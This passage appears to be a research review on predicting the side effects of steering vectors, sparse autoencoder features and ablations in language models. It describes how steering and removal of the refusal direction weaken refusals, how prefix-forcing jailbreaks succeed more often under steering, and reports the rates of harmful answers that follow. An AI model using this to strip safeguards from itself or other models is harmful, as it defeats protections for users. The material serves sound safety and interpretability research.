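Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and the layers in between halve the first coordinate while also adding its old value to the second. W then turns (x, y) into (0.5x, x + y). Let behavior A have the steering vector v = (1, 0), and let behavior B have the probe r = (−0.2, 0.9). Comparing the two directly gives

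⟨v, r⟩ = 1 × (−0.2) + 0 × 0.9 = −0.2

which suggests that steering toward A suppresses B. But by the time the change reaches the probe it has become Wv = (0.5, 1), and

⟨Wv, r⟩ = 0.5 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.9 = +0.8

so the forecast is that A amplifies B.

Predicting B's effect on A uses B's steering vector and A's probe. If the steering vector is (0, 1), which W leaves unchanged, and the probe is (1, −0.3), the forecast is −0.3, so steering toward B should suppress A. The method can therefore predict opposite signs for A's effect on B and B's effect on A. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is zero, which would suggest no effect in either case.

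Since W comes from unsteered replies, it describes how activations at the two layers vary together in ordinary text. Steering may push activations outside the range that ordinary text produces, and the real layers are not linear, so W could fit ordinary text well and still give wrong predictions for a steered model.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

Ong and colleagues tested the method on new sources by predicting a row of the matrix, and on new targets by predicting a column. They limited the main test to the 37 to 46 targets whose probes worked reliably on ordinary text. The table shows the range of average Spearman correlations across the three models and two kinds of test.

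| Method | What it needs | Correlation with measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Steering vectors | 0.14–0.28 |
| Cosine similarity, adjusted for normal variation in activations | Steering vectors and ordinary text | 0.21–0.32 |
| Direct comparison, ⟨v, r⟩ | Scored ordinary text | 0.22–0.34 |
| Propagation forecast, ⟨Wv, r⟩ | Scored ordinary text | 0.27–0.39 |
| Probes applied to the actual activation change | Running the steered model | 0.27–0.45 |
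| Copying the effects of the most similar measured behavior | A measured matrix | 0.32–0.52 |
| Reliability of the measurements | Repeated measurement | 0.79–0.91 |

The propagation forecast beat the direct comparison in all six tests, so W does help prediction. But the forecast's scores remain far below the reliability of the measurements, which is roughly the highest score any forecast could reach. On all 67 targets, including those with poor probes, its correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30.

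The forecast also benefited a little from steered data. W has one setting, which controls how strongly the fit shrinks W's weights, and the researchers chose it using the measured side effects of behaviors outside the test. With a fixed setting instead, the correlation for new sources fell from 0.35 to 0.27 on Gemma-3-4B and from 0.39 to 0.33 on Gemma-3-12B, but did not change on Qwen.

Among the 10% of cases where the forecast predicted the largest effects, it got the sign of the effect right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common sign was right 50% to 58% of the time. Plain cosine similarity was right on 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top 10%, and the difference between the two methods on matched cases was not statistically significant. Cosine similarity may do well here because its most confident predictions are for vectors that are strongly aligned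 or opposed.

The propagation forecast has a clearer advantage in coverage. It needs only a probe for the target, so it can make predictions for behaviors that have no working steering vector.

**Size.** The forecast is not a good way to find the largest side effects. The 10% of cases it ranked highest included only 18% to 23% of the largest tenth of measured effects. Flagging half of all cases raised this to 62–69%, but a developer would have to check half of the behaviors.

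The size of a side effect depends mainly on how sensitive the affected behavior (the target) is to steering in general. Of the nine largest effects that Ong and colleagues list for Gemma-3-4B, six are on initiative or on giving examples. The target alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the behavior the vector was built for (the source) explained 5% to 15%. When the researchers ranked targets by their average sensitivity to other vectors, 42% to 54% of the top five were among the most strongly affected, compared with 25% to 34% for the propagation forecast.

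Average sensitivity requires a measured matrix, so it is not available for a model that nobody has steered before. But a developer who plans to use many vectors on one model could measure a matrix once and reuse it. Adding the propagation forecast to the effects copied from the most similar behavior improved the predictions in all six tests.

The forecast can fail because W predicts the wrong activation change, or because the probe misreads a correctly predicted change. To separate these errors, Ong and colleagues ran the steered models and gave the actual activation changes to the same probes. The resulting predictions were significantly better than the forecast in only one of the six tests, and significantly worse in another. The probes are therefore the main weakness, and running the steered model to read its activations would do little to improve the predictions.

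The activations contain more information than these probes extract. When the researchers refitted the probes to the measured effects of other steering vectors, the correlation for new vectors rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. A probe trained on ordinary text learns which activations accompany a behavior, and these may differ from the activation changes that produce it. Better probes could improve the forecast a great deal, but refitting them required the kind of measurements that the forecast is meant to avoid.

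### Does overlap with the refusal direction predict harm?

The most common shortcut for predicting how a steering vector will affect safety is to compare it with the model's refusal direction, which is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean activation on harmless ones. Adding this direction makes a model refuse more, so a vector that points the opposite way should make it refuse less.

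Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found strong support for this idea in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models toward traits such as sycophancy and openness, then tried simple jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. One jailbreak tells the model to begin its reply with a given sentence. For this attack, the steering vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variance in how steering changed the success rate on five of the models. On the smallest model, Qwen 3B, it explained only 2%. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction, such as the one for sycophancy, made attacks more successful.

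Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *The Rogue Scalpel*. On 100 harmful requests that the unsteered models always refused, adding random vectors led to harmful answers 4.6% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. SAE features with harmless meanings led to harmful answers about as often, and the features that did so had almost no cosine similarity to the refusal direction.

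These findings are compatible. Vectors that strongly oppose the refusal direction may be dangerous, while others cause harm in a different way. Strength also matters, because a long enough vector in almost any direction may disrupt refusal. The vectors in Korznikov and colleagues' main test were 50% to 75% as long as a typical activation, whereas those Ong and colleagues used on the Gemma models were at most 10% as long.

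The results of Ong and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Li and colleagues. If the shortcut worked, vectors closer to the refusal direction should have made models refuse more. Across about 50 vectors per model, the correlation was instead slightly negative (−0.22, −0.13 and −0.11), and the confidence intervals excluded anything above +0.19. The choice of prompts may explain this. Ong and colleagues averaged over six sets, only one of which consisted of borderline-harmful requests, and they used no jailbreaks, so models had little reason to refuse most of the prompts.

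Overlap may not be the main cause of the harm, even where it predicts the harm well. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction, the average change in attack success shrank by only about 15% to 25% on the five larger models. Overlap may accompany other changes that cause more of the harm. The correlation is still useful for forecasting, but it could fail for vectors built in another way or for another purpose.

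Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried to find the harmful part of a vector directly. Instead of assuming that it lay along the refusal direction, they searched for a direction u to remove:

v* = v − ⟨v, u⟩u

They then scaled v* back to the length of v. They searched for a u that restored refusals of harmful requests while keeping the effect on the target behavior and not adding refusals of harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over three steered behaviors and seven conditions, six of them with jailbreaks.

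| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the refusal direction undid about 13%, 45% and 15% of the increase on the three models. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it on Llama and more than all of it on the Qwen models. The vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect on average. This is good evidence that a vector's harm to safety can be removed while keeping most or all of its intended effect.

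It is weaker evidence that the original vector contained a separate harmful part. Subtracting ⟨v, u⟩u can also make the model more likely to refuse, and the search rewarded a higher refusal rate than the unsteered model's. This may be why the Qwen models ended up safer than they were before steering.

The learned directions also differed between behaviors, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84. When Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5-7B and removed that average from a new vector for sycophancy, the increase in attack success fell from 10.6 to 4.7 percentage points. A fixed safety direction can therefore account for some of the harm from a new vector, but low overlap with that direction is not evidence that the vector is safe.

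The propagation forecast can't yet reliably predict which safety behaviors a steering vector will change. On four core safety behaviors, its average rank correlation was 0.175 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.232 on Qwen2.5-7B, and each ranking had only four items. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model before release, including with automated attacks, and repeating the tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

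## Which sparse autoencoder features will steer cleanly?

A sparse autoencoder offers thousands of ready-made steering vectors, so a developer can pick one instead of building it from contrasting examples. Each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector e determines when the feature is active, and the decoder vector d is what an active feature contributes to the rebuilt activation. In simplified form, with b a constant,

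feature's activity = max(0, h · e + b)

A feature's label usually comes from another language model, which reads texts on which the feature is highly active and describes what they have in common. Steering instead uses the feature's decoder direction d as the steering vector, and its effect depends on what the later layers do with d. A label such as "gender bias" can therefore accurately describe when the feature is active but be a poor predictor of what happens when a developer amplifies it.

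### Labels and effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, and measured the effects with multiple-choice questions. It kept the steering strength between −5 and 5, where the model's general knowledge stayed largely intact.

Some features did what their labels suggested. Amplifying "Multiple perspectives and balance" reduced several kinds of bias, including age bias by 17%. But increasing "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9 points. Prompting had comparable off-target effects in a small test, so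 they may not be specific to feature steering.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that activation records alone do not generally determine what an intervention will do. In one of their examples, two coordinates of the activation are always equal in ordinary text, but only the second affects the output. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but raising it doesn't change the output. Activations recorded on ordinary text can't reveal this because the two coordinates never differ there.

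For features selected by a statistical importance test in four models, a linear fit of the output on the feature's activity typically overstated the effect of a small steering push by a factor of 22 to 36. The model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the activation, predicted the effect of small pushes almost exactly. When the push was as large as the feature's maximum activity, the gradient still predicted the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that size, its prediction was off by more than half for most of them.

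AI agents that choose features from activations also have trouble finding ones that steer well. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on finding features for 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, among 131,072 features of Gemma-2-9B. The agents could write test texts and see which features activated, but could not try steering. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for distinguishing the concept from similar texts, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. The best steering score among the agents was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, because some of their features came from public presets for steering.

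A more interpretable feature isn't reliably better for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders and scored each one's interpretability by how well a judge model could predict which texts would activate its features. In about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering. The relationship disappeared when the researchers looked only at features with strong effects on the next token.

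### Input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that mainly detect something in the input from features that mainly affect the output. They first apply the logit lens to the decoder vector d and list the 20 tokens with the highest scores. Here the lens only identifies the tokens that steering should promote, whereas in earlier sections its output was the forecast.

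The input score compares this list with the tokens on which the feature is most active:

S_in = (top activating tokens that are on the list) / (all top activating tokens)

The output score comes from a brief trial. The researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature strongly during one forward pass. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

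P = (1 − r/V) × p

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. For example, suppose V is 1,000 and steering moves the best listed token from rank 100 and probability 0.001 to rank 1 and probability 0.8. P rises from 0.0009 to 0.7992, so the output score is about 0.80.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "primary". It had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". Few features scored high on both measures. High input scores were typical in the first half of the network, while high output scores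 were typical in the last third.

When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores above 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a short steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This test is somewhat circular because it counts the same tokens that define the output score. AxBench is a better test. In this benchmark, a judge model rates whether a reply shows the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The table gives the combined rating, from 0 to 2, for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

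| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares the filtered features with AxBench's original figures. Compared with the researchers' own unfiltered run, filtering multiplied the rating by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Each concept in the benchmark has one feature, so removing a feature removes its concept from the average. The output score is good at identifying features that won't work, but a developer who needs one of the discarded concepts must find another way to steer toward it.

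Other quick trials may work better than the output score. Wang and colleagues amplify a feature for one forward pass and measure how much the probabilities of the model's top few tokens change, regardless of which tokens they are. Features selected this way had steering scores 52.5% higher than features selected by output score.

Activations can still be useful if the labels are good. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labeled features by matching their activity to the tags users put on Stack Exchange posts. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum, and on several forums these features steered about as well as LoRA. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. Their results suggest that poor labels caused part of the earlier failures, although they also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, which the original benchmark did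 not do.

### Forecasting stability and collateral spread

Steering with a feature that promotes the right tokens may also have many side effects. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tries to predict these without running the steered model. The study covers 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added each feature's decoder vector at strength 1 to the last token of Wikipedia passages, including some where the feature was inactive.

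The first outcome is stability, which measures whether steering has a similar effect in different passages. If Δ_i is the change in all the output scores (logits) on passage i, and Δ̄ is the average change, then

stability = average of |cos(Δ_i, Δ̄)|

Suppose there are only two tokens, and steering changes their scores by (3, 0) on two passages and (0, 3) on a third. The average change is (2, 1), the cosines between each change and this average are 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45, and the stability is 0.75. Because stability uses the absolute value of each cosine, a feature whose effect is sometimes exactly reversed can still have a stability of 1. Duan also calculates a signed version without this flaw, but the main screening test uses the absolute one.

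The second outcome is collateral spread. Duan counts how many features in a later layer change their activity by more than 0.05, out of a fixed set of frequently active ones, and divides by the size of the effect on the output:

collateral = (average number of later features that change) / (average length of Δ_i)

If steering changes 12 later features and Δ_i has length 4, the collateral is 3. The count includes intended effects as well as side effects. For example, a feature for Paris might properly activate later features for France, and these would count as collateral.

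Duan used four families of predictors, all available before steering:

- Decoder geometry includes the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors and "crowding", the average absolute cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and its nearest neighbors.
- Activation statistics describe how often and how strongly the feature is active.
- Co-activation statistics describe which other features tend to be active at the same time.
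- The direct-logit footprint is the logit lens applied to d, summarized by its size and how widely it spreads over the vocabulary.

Crowding should matter because a small push of size α along direction d changes a later feature j by roughly α(g_j · d), where g_j is the gradient of that feature's activity. If d resembles many other directions, it is more likely to overlap with many of these gradients.

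A regression that left out the activation-strength predictors ranked unseen features fairly well. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 to 0.59 with signed stability and 0.38 to 0.63 with the number of later features changed. Both measures were hardest to predict for Gemma.

The best predictor varied by model. In GPT-2, crowding was the strongest predictor of the collateral count (correlation 0.47). In Pythia and Llama, the strongest was the size of the direct-logit footprint (0.39 and 0.46). In Gemma, it was the length of the encoder vector, which correlated at 0.35 with signed stability. Decoder geometry as a whole predicted the collateral count well in GPT-2 (0.51) but hardly at all in Pythia (0.09). The general procedure therefore transfers between models better than any rule such as "avoid crowded features", but it has to be refitted on steered examples from each new model.

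### Does the screen pick better features?

As a practical test, Duan trained the regression on some features and used it to rank others for high stability and low collateral. Duan then steered on new passages with 25 to 32 features from each end of the ranking. The two groups had similar predicted effect sizes.

| Model | Stability: predicted clean / messy | Collateral: predicted clean / messy | Significant difference |
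|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450 | Collateral |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281 | Collateral |

The collateral result for Llama is the most useful because the reduction is large (26%) and the two groups of features had almost the same effect on the output. In Pythia, the predicted-clean features had larger effects, which may explain some of their stability. The collateral result for GPT-2 is less certain than its stability result because it is significant under one correction for multiple tests but not under a stricter one.

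Comparing the two ends of the ranking may also overstate the screen's usefulness, because a developer without a screen would choose features more or less at random, not from the bottom. In Gemma, randomly chosen features had a collateral of 0.434, practically the same as the predicted-clean group's 0.433. In GPT-2, the predicted-clean features were significantly more stable than random ones, but their advantage in collateral was not significant.

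The choice of autoencoder also matters. When Duan replaced a Llama autoencoder of about 32,000 features with one of about 128,000, the regression still predicted well, but the main screen no longer produced a significant difference on either outcome.

Duan measured all of these outcomes inside the model or from its output scores and sampled no text, so the study predicts one internal quantity from another. The steering was also very weak. Duan measured the change in next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The largest averages in the screening test were about 0.007, in Pythia, which is roughly the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 56% of the time. At a strength high enough to be useful, a feature that is clean by these measures could still cause side effects that a reader would notice, like the judged side effects that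 Ong and colleagues found for difference-of-means vectors.

### Predicting how strongly one must steer

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, use similar geometric measures to predict a change in generated text. They define a feature's steering threshold as

α* = the lowest tested strength that raises the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points

The researchers first selected features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and had some effect on the output. They then steered with up to 300 of these features per model at strengths from 0.25 to 20, sampled replies to 100 safety-related prompts, and counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot".

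The paper's main predictor is neighbor density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and its 50 nearest neighbors. Computing it requires only the autoencoder's weights. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, density had a Spearman correlation of −0.55 with the threshold steering strength α*, so denser features tended to need weaker steering. In one condition on Gemma-2-2B, density predicted α* better than the change in refusals from a weak trial at strength 1 did (−0.44 against −0.34).

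A plausible explanation is that steering with a feature also pushes the model along the directions of its neighbors, which helps if the neighbors promote the same behavior. The neighbors of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding similar features improves steering, which also fits this explanation.

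The forecast can rank features by how easily they steer, but it can't predict the steering strength each one needs. Across the Gemma conditions and one Llama layer, it distinguished features with a threshold of 3 or less from harder ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.82, but regressions explained almost none of the variance in the threshold's actual value. The correlations on Llama-3.1-8B were no stronger than −0.27. On Qwen3-8B, density did not rank the features that responded, and the features that never reached the threshold tended to be more crowded. The relationship also vanished near the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, where strong steering made the replies incoherent.

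The threshold is uncertain because the phrase search found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified. Khan and colleagues argue that the true relationship is therefore stronger than the measured one, which is likely if the missed refusals are spread evenly across features.

These results suggest a possible trade-off. Crowded features needed less steering strength to change refusals in Gemma, but they disturbed more of the later features in GPT-2 and were less stable in Pythia. The lower strength might make up for the extra disturbance. One could test this by steering each feature at its own α* and having a judge score the replies for other behaviors, but Khan and colleagues leave off-target effects to later work.

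## Do quick estimates predict what an ablation or a factual edit will do?

Ablation raises the same question as steering, but with far more candidates to check. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, computes about 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing the effect of changing each one takes a separate forward pass, so researchers estimate the effects instead.

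### Two ways to avoid running every ablation

The simplest estimate is direct logit attribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, start from the fact that the final residual stream is the sum of everything the model's components have written to it. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be these contributions, and let w be the row of the output matrix for the correct next token. If one treats the final normalization as fixed and includes it in w, the token's score is

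score ≈ w · c₁ + w · c₂ + … + constant

The term w · cᵢ is the direct effect of component i. If w is (1, 2) and an attention head writes (0.3, 0.1), the head's direct effect is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so removing the head should lower the score by about 0.5. One ordinary forward pass gives the direct effect of every component. But the estimate leaves out how later layers use a component's output, so it can miss an early head that matters only because later heads use its result.

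Attribution patching includes these indirect effects. It approximates activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt, and measures the change in some output score L. The approximation is

estimated effect = (n_other − n_clean) · ∂L/∂n

where n_clean and n_other are the component's activations on the two prompts, and ∂L/∂n is the gradient of L at n_clean. If the activation changes by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.4, 0.1), the estimated effect is 0.7. Putting zero in place of n_other gives an estimate for deleting the component.

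Exact patching needs a forward pass for every component. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components on a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass. Kramár and colleagues use it to rank the components, then patch the highest-ranked ones to check the estimates.

### Where the gradient goes wrong

The formula assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from one value to the other. Kramár and colleagues found two situations where this assumption causes the method to miss important components.

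The first is saturation. An attention head gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are two tokens, with scores of 10 and 0. The first token's weight is 0.99995, and a small change in its score barely alters this. If patching lowers the score from 10 to −10, the weight falls almost to zero, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.0009. Recomputing the softmax with the patched value, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, fixes this. It takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all heads together. In a test on Pythia-12B, this fix accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

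The second is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, which is ten times too small. The fix, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −1.98, the estimate is the direct effect of 2.0. Researchers are then less likely to overlook such a component, but the average does not estimate the total effect, so measuring that still requires a real ablation.

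A small gradient can also be accurate but misleading. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that divides its attention equally between two tokens carrying the same information. Removing either token's attention score makes the softmax move the weight to the other token, so the output stays the same. Only removing both scores changes the output. The gradient correctly predicts that removing one score will do little, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing both.

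Gradients can also overstate an effect. When X is 3, the product of 4X and 5X is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting X to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient formula predicts a fall of 360 because it counts X once for each factor. Edin and colleagues halve the gradient at such products and flatten the softmax during the backward pass. Their method achieved the best results on a benchmark for finding the components responsible for a behavior. It is designed to estimate the effect of changing several components together, so it may suit edits like Haseeb and Tahir's replacement of five heads better than edits to a single head.

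### When other components make up for the loss

Even an exact direct effect can be a poor forecast. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of individual attention heads with the output of the same heads on unrelated text, then compared the change in the correct token's score with the change in the head's direct effect. They call the difference self-repair:

self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

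If a head has a direct effect of 0.5, replacing its output brings that effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the model has offset 0.3 of the expected drop.

The researchers found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families, on ordinary text rather than a special task. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's score rose after the ablation. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relationship to the observed change, so direct logit attribution could not predict the result on a given token.

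Part of the repair comes from the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and amplifies what remains. If S and S′ are the sizes before and after, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With an original score of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in size undoes more than a third of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally erase some of the head's output and erase less once the head is ablated. Different neurons do this on different prompts, and Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

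In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it does have one. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false version. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. They then changed the core neurons by different amounts and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

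They measure each change as a dose λ. If m is the average of a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is the activation on the other statement minus the activation on the current one, then setting the neuron to a value v gives

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the false version, so m is 3. For the true statement, Δ is −2. Leaving the neuron at 4 gives a dose of 1, setting it to the midpoint of 3 gives 0, and setting it to 2 gives −1. Setting it to zero, a common form of ablation, gives −3. Zero ablation therefore pushes the neuron three times as far below the midpoint as the false statement does, which is much more than removing its information about whether the statement is true. The dose also varies between pairs of statements, so the same ablation is stronger on some prompts than on others.

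Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component r to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

If own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3, the component contributes −2 in the unedited model, so it opposes the correct answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes 1, and at −1 it contributes 4. On this account, the component was already counteracting the core neuron before the ablation, which left it less to counteract. A researcher who saw only the ablation would think that the component had started compensating for the loss.

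The slope γ_r reliably differed from zero for 68 of the 81 later components tested. It was negative for 52 of these, so they made up for some of the loss. The other 16 had positive slopes and made the loss worse. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects of doses in between with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

If this is right, one could forecast self-repair by measuring the slopes, but that requires interventions. The weights alone give a rougher forecast. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core neuron's output tended to have larger slopes, with a Spearman correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 depending on the model. But alignment does not predict the slope's sign, so we can't use it to tell which components will compensate and which will make the loss worse.

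The evidence comes mainly from one answer token in one task, and the researchers selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth. A test on a name-completion task in GPT-2 gave similar results for seven of ten heads. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. It is therefore too early to conclude that the same rule explains the noisy self-repair in ordinary text.

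### Copying a component in and taking it out

Self-repair is not the only reason that a patching result can be a bad forecast of an ablation. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the two can disagree even if no other component reacts. In the idealized model, each component adds a number to a decision score, and the sign of the total determines the answer. Let a_A and a_B be what a component adds on prompts A and B. The effects on prompt B are

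- patching in the value from A: a_A − a_B
- deleting the component: −a_B

The effect of patching a component from prompt A into prompt B depends on how its contribution differs between the prompts, while the effect of deleting it from B depends only on its contribution there. Suppose two components each add 1 to a score on A and −0.5 on B, for totals of 2 and −1, and the score's sign determines the answer. Copying either component from A to B raises B's score from −1 to 0.5, which reverses the answer. Deleting either one raises it only to −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. Either component is therefore sufficient to reverse the answer by patching, but neither is necessary for the original answer.

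This matters for attribution patching because a researcher may use it with a second prompt and then delete the components it ranks highest. Even perfect estimates of the patching effects could then predict the effects of the deletions poorly. To predict those effects, one should use the value that the deletion will produce in the formula.

Real networks also depart from the idealized model because changing one component changes the inputs of others. Khemais measured this interaction in small transformers under 39 ablations. The larger the interaction, the worse the idealized model predicted the edited network's behavior (a correlation of −0.83).

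Patching a learned direction needs even more caution. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) study methods that search for the part of an activation with the desired effect on the output. Patching this part often changes the output more than patching the whole activation. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole changes a score by 1 and the learned part changes it by 3, the rest must change it by about −2. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the same method to match the total effect of switching prompts rather than to maximize the effect. Such a large effect may therefore not be strong evidence that the method has found where the model stores a concept.

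### Does the first token predict refusal?

Removing the refusal direction is a useful test of quick estimates because refusals are easy to recognize and often begin with the first token. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed this direction from the activations at every layer and token in 13 chat models, which then refused far fewer harmful requests.

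To choose the direction, the researchers had to compare candidates from many layers and token positions. Instead of generating full replies for each one, they used the probability that the reply would start with a typical refusal token, such as "I" in "I cannot":

P_refusal = sum of the probabilities of the refusal tokens

refusal score = log(P_refusal / (1 − P_refusal))

A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 2.2 means about 90%. Like the token probabilities discussed earlier, the score is a narrow measure of behavior, not a purely internal signal. Arditi and colleagues showed that it separated harmful from harmless instructions on Gemma 2B. They based their main results on full replies, which they checked for refusal phrases and harmful content.

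Those replies also depended on conditions that a single score may not reflect. The edited Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it.

Later studies show more clearly how closely the first token matches refusal in full replies. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), "I" opened the large majority of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its other answers. The same was true of "I" and "As" for Qwen3-8B. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a weaker result for the probability of one opening, "I can't", in Llama-3.2-3B. That opening covered about 88% of refusals in a set of 11,000 labeled replies, but its probability distinguished refusals from other replies with an AUROC of only 0.764. These results are compatible, because how a reply actually starts can be very informative even if the probability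 of one opening is only a moderate predictor.

*Centered Ablation* (2026) uses stored activations to predict the first token of a model's reply after an ablation at the last layer. The predicted token matched the actual one more than 96% of the time on seven models, but only 82.1% on Gemma-2-9B. On that model, the edit removed the opening refusal, but the rest of the reply still avoided the request.

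Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, found a larger gap between an edit's effect on the first token and its effect on the reply. They removed the refusal direction at one layer in four models that accept spoken requests. They then measured the change in the margin between the scores of typical refusal openings and those of openings such as "Sure", and counted how many refusals turned into harmful answers.

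| Model | Margin before | Change | Sum | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.25 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | −1.48 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 5.43 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 2.15 | 0% |

The size of the change in the margin predicts harmful answers poorly. Ultravox had the largest drop but gave few harmful answers. The starting margin plus the change is a better predictor, since the two models whose sum still favored refusal were also the two that rarely gave harmful answers. This explanation is tentative because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs. The sum also does not rank Qwen and Voxtral correctly.

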